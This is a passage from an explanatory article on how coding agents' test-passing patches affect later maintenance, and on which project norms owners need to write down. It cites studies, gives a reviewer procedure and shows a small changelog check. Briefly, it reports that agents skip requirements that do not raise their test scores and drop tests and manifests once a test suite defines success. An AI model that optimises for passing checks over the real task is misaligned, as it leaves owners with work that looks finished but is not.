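The 1.9% is so low partly because agents had to repair faults nobody had told them about. But even on the new task alone, agents did 7.6 points worse when their code already failed earlier tests. When their code passed them all, starting from it did not measurably hurt their results.

Patel and colleagues did find a disadvantage, although the agents' code in their study also passed the existing tests. The difference may be due to the tests, because Pan and colleagues' tests checked the behaviour that the agent had just added. The changes were also small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, which leaves little room for bad structure. Neither study followed a project long enough to show what happens after dozens of changes.

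In one of their examples, two patches pass the same tests but lead to different results later. The task was to make a scheduling library called parse_crontab work under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole file. The agent, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changed only the places the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. Later code from the project's history used `xrange` elsewhere in the file. The agent then had to add support for schedules that end on a Sunday. It succeeded when it started from the developer's code, but when it started from its own, eight of the ten tests failed because `xrange` was undefined.

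The later code in the benchmark came from a project where the name still worked. In a normal project, whoever wrote that code would probably have noticed the missing name at once. The repair would have been easy, but it would not have been needed with the developer's version.

### When agents do the maintenance

Careful structure might seem to matter less if agents make all the later changes, because an agent can find and edit six copies of a rule in seconds and doesn't get bored.

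In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested this in May with six pairs of codebases. Each pair behaved the same, but one codebase was much messier, with longer functions, duplicated logic or more warnings from a code analyser. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made almost no difference to correctness.

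On the cleaner code, the agent read 7.1% less text and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The reduction in reading came mainly from tasks that involved several parts of a program. But the agent read more on the cleaner version in 11 of the 27 tasks designed to touch the messy code. Splitting a long function into many small ones sometimes gave it more places to look.

Other studies also found modest effects. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had agents review and fix 465 contributions written by other agents. Each extra point on CodeHealth's 1 to 10 scale was associated with a 3.5% to 6.1% lower token cost, but the association disappeared once they accounted for file size. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Hagatulah and colleagues (2026) found that medium-sized models were 15% to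 30% less likely to break code when restructuring it if the code was healthy, while Claude Code showed no significant difference. Some of these researchers work for companies that sell code-quality tools, so they had little reason to understate the benefits.

The objection is therefore partly right. Current evidence gives little reason to reject a patch just because its functions are long, if only capable agents will ever edit it. But an agent still needs to find every place where a rule applies, and it often starts each task with no memory of the last one. The agents in the October study rarely repaired the faults they inherited and sometimes copied them. For example, one agent reused its own faulty way of splitting text in the next feature.

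People may also have to take over from an agent. Doernenburg wanted CCMenu to show a picture of the person who had started each build. Both of his agents got this badly wrong, and he found it easier to write that part himself.

### A procedure for reviewers

Before accepting a patch, a reviewer can look for two faults that make later changes risky, and then try making one of those changes. Here is how this would work for the ledger.

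The reviewer should check each rule in the patch for duplicates by asking how many places would have to change if the bank changed the rule. Searching for the rule's error message, its constants and the names it uses will find many of the copies. An agent can look for copies that are worded differently, but the reviewer should check that they express the same rule.

A reviewer can look for **bypassed abstractions**, which are places where the patch repeats the details of shared code, such as `take`, instead of calling it. To find them, the reviewer can list the functions that already do part of the requested work and check that the patch calls them. In the version with the shared rule, only `take` should subtract from a balance. A simple test can search the code for `ledger[...] -=` and fail if it appears outside `take`, though it would miss a subtraction written another way.

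**The owner can try one plausible next change.** They pick something the bank may want, such as dollar accounts, and don't mention it to the agent until the patch is finished, because the agent might otherwise prepare for that one change and neglect the rest. A new agent session then makes the change in a separate copy of the project. The request should describe what customers need without naming the functions to edit.

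The reviewer runs all the old tests and tries each of the six kinds of payment from a dollar account. The diff shows how many places the agent had to edit for one rule, and the new tests show whether it missed any. The edit count and test results are better evidence than the time or cost of a single trial. When Trivedi and Schmitt repeated the same task ten times on the same code, the most expensive run typically used about 2.5 times as much input as the cheapest.

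If the trial needed the same edit in six places, the owner can discard it and ask the agent to move the rule into one function before the owner accepts the original patch. Moving the rule shouldn't alter any behaviour, so all the existing tests should still pass, including those for refused payments. The agent should combine only rules that the bank expects to change together. If fees will soon follow a different overdraft rule, they should keep a separate function.

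## Deciding which engineering norms must be written down

A patch can pass every test and be well structured but still break a convention of its project, such as always adding a line to the changelog or always raising an error when the code refuses a payment. Competent contributors follow these conventions, called engineering norms, whether or not anyone has written them down. Few projects write down all their norms, so anyone who gives work to a coding agent has to decide which ones to spell out.

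One view is that few engineering norms need to be written down. Models learn many habits from the human code they trained on, such as choosing sensible names and documenting functions, and they can pick up a project's conventions by reading the surrounding code.

The opposing view is that models learn the norms most projects share but miss those specific to one project. They may also drop habits that tests don't check. For example, the agents in an earlier section stopped writing package manifests and their own tests once a supplied test suite defined success.

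### How maintainers judge patches that pass

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks. Five models wrote the patches, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

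Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests reject good work. The tests had done so on only one of the 27 tasks these patches covered.

The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted it or asked for changes and gave their main reason. Because these decisions are partly a matter of taste, METR also had them review 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those.

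METR used this figure as the baseline, so if maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Before the adjustment, acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the share of tasks on which patches passed the tests. After it, the gap was 24.2 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on a little over half of the tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their patches on just under a quarter, or about a third after the adjustment.

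Only part of the gap concerns norms. The maintainers chose among three main reasons for a rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, which included ignoring the project's standards. Only the last reason concerns norms, and it was also where the models differed most clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker at it than Anthropic's models.

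METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems, and it does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers had no automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. Even the newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

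*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) tested newer models on a similar question. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down what they would require before merging a patch for each of 150 tasks. A patch that breaks any hard requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score also depends on less serious matters such as style. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, scored 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores mix correctness with norms, so they can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, also sells a coding agent.

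In one task, the agent had to route every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the old output stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, the first line of each long warning will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made it a hard requirement that every line go through `LOG_WARNING`, although the task description didn't mention multi-line warnings.

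### Norms that agents follow unprompted

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, measured norms separately from correctness. For 121 tasks in six Python projects, they identified 160 norms and wrote automatic checks for them. They sorted the norms into two groups. Behavioural norms concern how the program works, for example by requiring its public interface to stay compatible with older versions. Contribution norms concern the code's style and what should accompany it, such as tests, documentation and changelog entries.

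The table shows how often three small models followed the norms in October 2026 without added guidance. The last column covers norms of both kinds that the task description didn't fully state.

| Model | Behavioural norms | Contribution norms | Norms not fully stated in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 34% | 52% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95% | 32% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 88% | 25% | 43% |

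The results give some support to both views. The agents followed nearly all the behavioural norms, though partly because code that violates them often doesn't work. They missed about two thirds or more of the contribution norms, which functional tests don't check.

The lack of credit can't be the whole explanation, though. In one task, Qwen extended a function in Jinja, a library for filling in page templates. It also wrote tests, updated the function's documentation and noted the change in behaviour there, even though the task's 171 functional checks didn't require any of this. But it didn't add a changelog entry, which Jinja's contribution guide also requires. This may be because Qwen has seen far more projects that require tests than projects that require changelog entries.

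Agents can also miss a norm that is visible in the code they are editing. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into pieces for language models, repairs certain damaged characters when its encoder rejects them, and a comment explains why. DeepSeek added a second way to call the same encoder but left out the repair, and the code still passed all 18 functional checks.

Agents may not follow a convention even if it is old and public. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, reported how often agents used the framework's own functions. Claude Fable 5.1 recalled the relevant function unprompted in 26 of 63 runs and came across it in output in another nine. In the remaining 28, it passed over the function or wrote its own version. Claude Opus 5 recalled the function in 20 of 63 runs. One of these functions, `quote_column_name`, is nearly as old as the framework's database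 layer, yet no earlier model had mentioned it unprompted.

### Why further attempts don't help

*DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) found that agents' misses are far from random, so an owner can't rely on asking for several patches and keeping the best to get a norm followed. The study removed some of the requirements from each of 49 small programming problems, then used hidden tests to check for them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions to every problem.

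On average, 54.5% of Claude's solutions that passed the visible test broke at least one hidden requirement, compared with 63.5% of GPT-4.1's. On 45 of the 47 problems that counted for Claude, either all of its passing solutions broke a hidden requirement or none did. The same was true of GPT-4.1 on 42 of 46 problems.

One problem asked for the unique elements of a list, with a hidden requirement to return them in ascending order. Every solution from both models that passed the visible test failed this requirement. Another problem, which asked for the prime factors of a number, also required ascending order, and every solution met the requirement because the usual method finds the smallest factors first. So whether a model meets a requirement can depend on whether the usual way of writing the program happens to satisfy it.

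The averages of 54.5% and 63.5% are weak evidence about real norms, because some of the hidden requirements were arbitrary, such as reversing the text if it contains no letters, and no colleague would have guessed them. Five attempts are also too few to distinguish "always" from "usually", since a model that misses a requirement 90% of the time will miss it in all five attempts 59% of the time. Even so, the clustering is far too strong to be chance.

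The calculation below shows how this affects repeated attempts. Suppose an agent misses 55% of a project's unstated norms, and the owner asks for five patches.

- If each miss were independent, all five patches would break a given norm with a probability of 0.55⁵, or about 5%. At least one patch would follow it 95% of the time.
- If the agent always misses the same 55% of norms and always follows the rest, all five patches break a given norm 55% of the time, exactly as one patch would.

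In the second case, the patches all agree, so a majority vote changes nothing and comparing them doesn't expose the problem. Even when patches differ, someone has to know the norm to pick the right one, and that person can write it down.

### Finding out whether a norm is obvious

A project's owner has followed its norms for years, and so is badly placed to judge which of them can be left unwritten. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to use the models themselves as readers. Its main aim was to audit benchmarks. For each patch that had passed, an agent looked for requirements of the task that the benchmark hadn't tested, and wrote tests for them. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour. Of 4,487 passing patches by models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, 34.4% failed at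 least one such test.

Some of those requirements were only implied, so the team needed a rule for deciding when an agent should have known. For a requirement q, they calculate

ρ(q) = models that skip q / models with patches that pass the benchmark

A model skips q if most of its passing patches fail the test for it. The team counts models instead of patches so that a model with many runs doesn't dominate. There are three cases:

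- The task description states q. Any patch that breaks it is at fault, however many models skip it.
- The description doesn't state q, and ρ(q) is at most 1/2. Most models do it unprompted, so a reader can infer it, and a patch that breaks it is at fault.
- The description doesn't state q, and ρ(q) is above 1/2. The requirement is ambiguous, and the fault lies with the description.

By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark had an ambiguous requirement. One task required a flag called `is_following_end` on a scrolling log display. The flag could mean only that the display is showing the newest entry, or also that it will scroll automatically when more entries arrive. The reference solution used the second meaning, but all 30 patches used the first. Yao and colleagues note that one more sentence and an example in the description would have removed the ambiguity.

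They also warn that agents may understand a requirement and skip it anyway, because meeting it doesn't improve their test scores or because they were told to make minimal changes. Benchmark designers need to distinguish this from a failure to understand the requirement, but a project's owner has to write the requirement down either way. If the agent skipped it knowingly, the owner will probably need an automatic check as well.

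An owner can apply the method on a small scale by choosing a few finished tasks to which a norm applied, giving them to the agent without mentioning the norm, and counting how often it complies. The agent's own results matter more than how most models behave, since that agent will be doing the work. On any one task, an agent usually follows the norm every time or misses it every time, so trying several different tasks once is better than repeating one task several times. If Haing and colleagues had tested only the prime factors task, they would have concluded that models always sort their results.

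### Collecting norms and passing them on

He and colleagues built a tool, RepoNorm, that collects a project's norms before any task begins. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts stated rules from contribution guides, settings and other documents.
2. It looks for patterns in the code that might reflect an unwritten rule.
3. It searches for counterexamples, consults the project's history if necessary, and then accepts the rule, rejects it or sets it aside for review. It can also narrow a rule that is too broad.
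4. It files each accepted rule under the part of the project where it applies, together with the evidence.

The third step matters because a pattern found in some functions may not hold for similar ones. Several Jinja functions that reduce a list to one value return a special "undefined" result when the list is empty, but `sum` returns zero and `join` returns an empty string. The tool therefore narrowed its rule about empty lists from all such functions to those that pick one element from the list, such as `first` and `last`.

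When the models had access to the collected norms, compliance with contribution norms rose from 34% to 49% for DeepSeek, from 32% to 43% for Qwen and from 25% to 33% for Gemini. Compliance with behavioural norms hardly changed. DeepSeek's patches passed all the functional tests and norm checks on only 10 of the 121 tasks, up from four, and the other two models' patches did so on six and two. Increases this small could be due to chance.

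In a second set of runs, the agents received general documentation of each project, written by another tool. This did not consistently improve compliance, perhaps because the documentation described how each project works and the agents still had to determine which parts were obligations.

The agents still missed at least half of the contribution norms, partly because the tool had not found most of them. Its default list fully covered only 35 of the 160 norms that mattered for the tasks, and 86% of its sampled entries were correct in every detail. A longer list, which included rules that another model had reviewed and accepted, covered 84 of the 160, but only 75% of its sampled entries were correct. An owner can use such a list as a draft and strike out what is wrong, which takes less effort than listing every norm from memory.

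Most owners put norms in an instruction file, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which coding agents read when they start work. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues found that agents generally follow these files but don't consistently solve more tasks with them. This isn't a reason to drop the files, because norms such as adding a changelog entry don't affect whether functional tests pass. But an owner shouldn't expect a file of norms to make the agent better at programming.

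### What each further rule costs

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, May 2026) suggests caution about writing down every norm, even if agents follow written rules. In its experiment, agents had to build the same web service from scratch in 80 variants. All variants had to behave the same way, which 291 automatic checks tested, but the number of structural rules in the instructions varied. The least restrictive instructions named only the web framework, while the most restrictive also required a division into four layers, a particular database, and a particular library for communicating with it.

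Eight combinations of model and agent product passed more than half of the checks at the lowest level. Their pass rates were on average 30 percentage points lower at the highest level.

| Agent | Framework only | All structural rules |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands | 95.6% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.2 in Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands | 73.0% | 27.6% |

The agents mostly built what the rules described but got the service's behaviour wrong. Dente and colleagues gave a program a score of zero if it broke a rule, but the average loss would still have been 28 points without that penalty.

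The rules differed widely in how much they lowered agents' scores. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered scores by 19.3 points on average, requiring SQLite by 14.3, and requiring a division into layers by 9.1. Requiring a library for communicating with the database lowered them by 1.5 points or less, which is too little to distinguish from zero. A database gives the agent more to build and more ways to fail, whereas the choice of library only determines how it does work it has to do anyway. Much of the decay therefore probably reflects harder tasks rather than confusion from long lists of rules, and a rule requiring a changelog should lower scores far less than one requiring a database.

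Agents also struggle when the rules are left unwritten. Dente and colleagues removed features from existing projects that already had the layers, the database and the library, then asked agents to put them back. The agents had to infer the conventions from the code. Only GPT-5.2 completely succeeded in more than half of its attempts, and it did so in only one of the two agent products. None of the models in this study is among the strongest of late 2026.

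Even a cheap rule takes up room, however. With RepoNorm's lists, the agents used 34% more text and 25% more time than without any guidance. The owner can weigh a rule like this:

a (m₀ − m₁) L > c

Here a is the share of tasks to which the norm applies, m₀ is the chance that the agent breaks the norm when it is unstated, and m₁ is the chance when it is stated. L is the loss from a violation, and c is the loss from having the norm in the instructions for every task. The norm is worth stating if the left side is larger.

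Suppose a changelog rule applies to half of all tasks. The agent forgets the entry 90% of the time without the rule and 20% of the time with it, and each omission takes up 10 minutes of a reviewer's time. Stating the rule saves an average of 0.5 × 0.7 × 10, or 3.5 minutes per task. A rule about naming style might apply to every task but lower the chance of a violation only from 2% to 1%. If each violation takes up one minute, that rule saves an average of 0.6 seconds per task.

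Nobody has measured c for individual norms, so the formula is useful mainly for clear cases like these two. It also shows the advantage of filing rules by folder, as RepoNorm does. An agent editing the bank's website then doesn't have to read the ledger's rules.

### Three norms for the ledger

The ledger's owner can start by leaving out whatever the agent already does and writing down only the norms particular to the project. Important norms should also have an automatic check where possible, because a written rule makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

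| Norm | Without instructions, the agent | Written rule | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names are in lower case with underscores | Follows it almost always | None | The project's style checker |
| A patch that changes how money moves adds a line to `CHANGES.md` for the bank's auditors | Almost never follows it | In the instruction file from the start | Fails if `ledger.py` changes and `CHANGES.md` doesn't |
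| A refused payment raises `ValueError` | Follows it on some tasks | Added after a rejected patch | A refusal test for every function that takes money out |

The naming norm is standard in Python, so writing it down would add almost nothing. A style checker can still enforce it without taking up any of the agent's attention.

No agent could guess that the auditors read `CHANGES.md`. The rule should say when it applies, and give the reason, so that the agent can tell that correcting a comment in `ledger.py` doesn't need an entry. The check is a few lines long:

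```python
def check_changelog(changed_files):
    if "ledger.py" in changed_files and "CHANGES.md" not in changed_files:
        raise SystemExit("Add a line to CHANGES.md for the auditors, "
                         "or ask the owner for an exception.")
```

This check can raise a false alarm when only a comment has changed, which is why its message mentions exceptions. It also can't tell whether the new entry is true, so a person still has to read it. He and colleagues tested their own checks on 341 deliberate violations and caught 302. All 39 they missed involved misleading documentation, because the checks only looked for a change in the right place.

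The owner hasn't thought of the third norm as a rule, because `take` already raises `ValueError` and every human contributor has copied that behavior. Then an agent adds a function for charging fees that returns `False` when the account doesn't have enough money. This is the same mistake as in the rewritten `take` from the previous section, and the owner rejects the patch.

If the owner explains a mistake only in the review, the agent may repeat it in the next session. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026) describes a procedure for such cases. If a written rule already covers the mistake, the agent repairs the patch and the rules stay as they are. If not, a person approves the correct behaviour and the narrowest general rule that the case supports, and the failed case can become a permanent test.

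For the fee function, that rule is "a function that refuses to take money out raises `ValueError`". "Never return `False`" would be too broad, because a function that reports whether an account is open can correctly return `False`. The owner can then run the new refusal test on the rejected patch, and the test should fail.

Castle and Rubeck give only slight evidence for writing down the rule as well as keeping the case. They tried the procedure once, with GPT-5.4-mini alone, on a small invented application. A program rebuilt from the written rules passed 17 of 21 cases that the agent hadn't seen, while one built from the collected examples alone passed 14. The difference may be luck, since it comes from a single run.

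The list grows with every rejection, so it also needs pruning. When the owner switches to a new model, they can repeat the earlier trial by giving the model a few past tasks without the written rules. They can then remove any rules it follows unprompted from the instruction file, but should keep the automatic checks for those rules.
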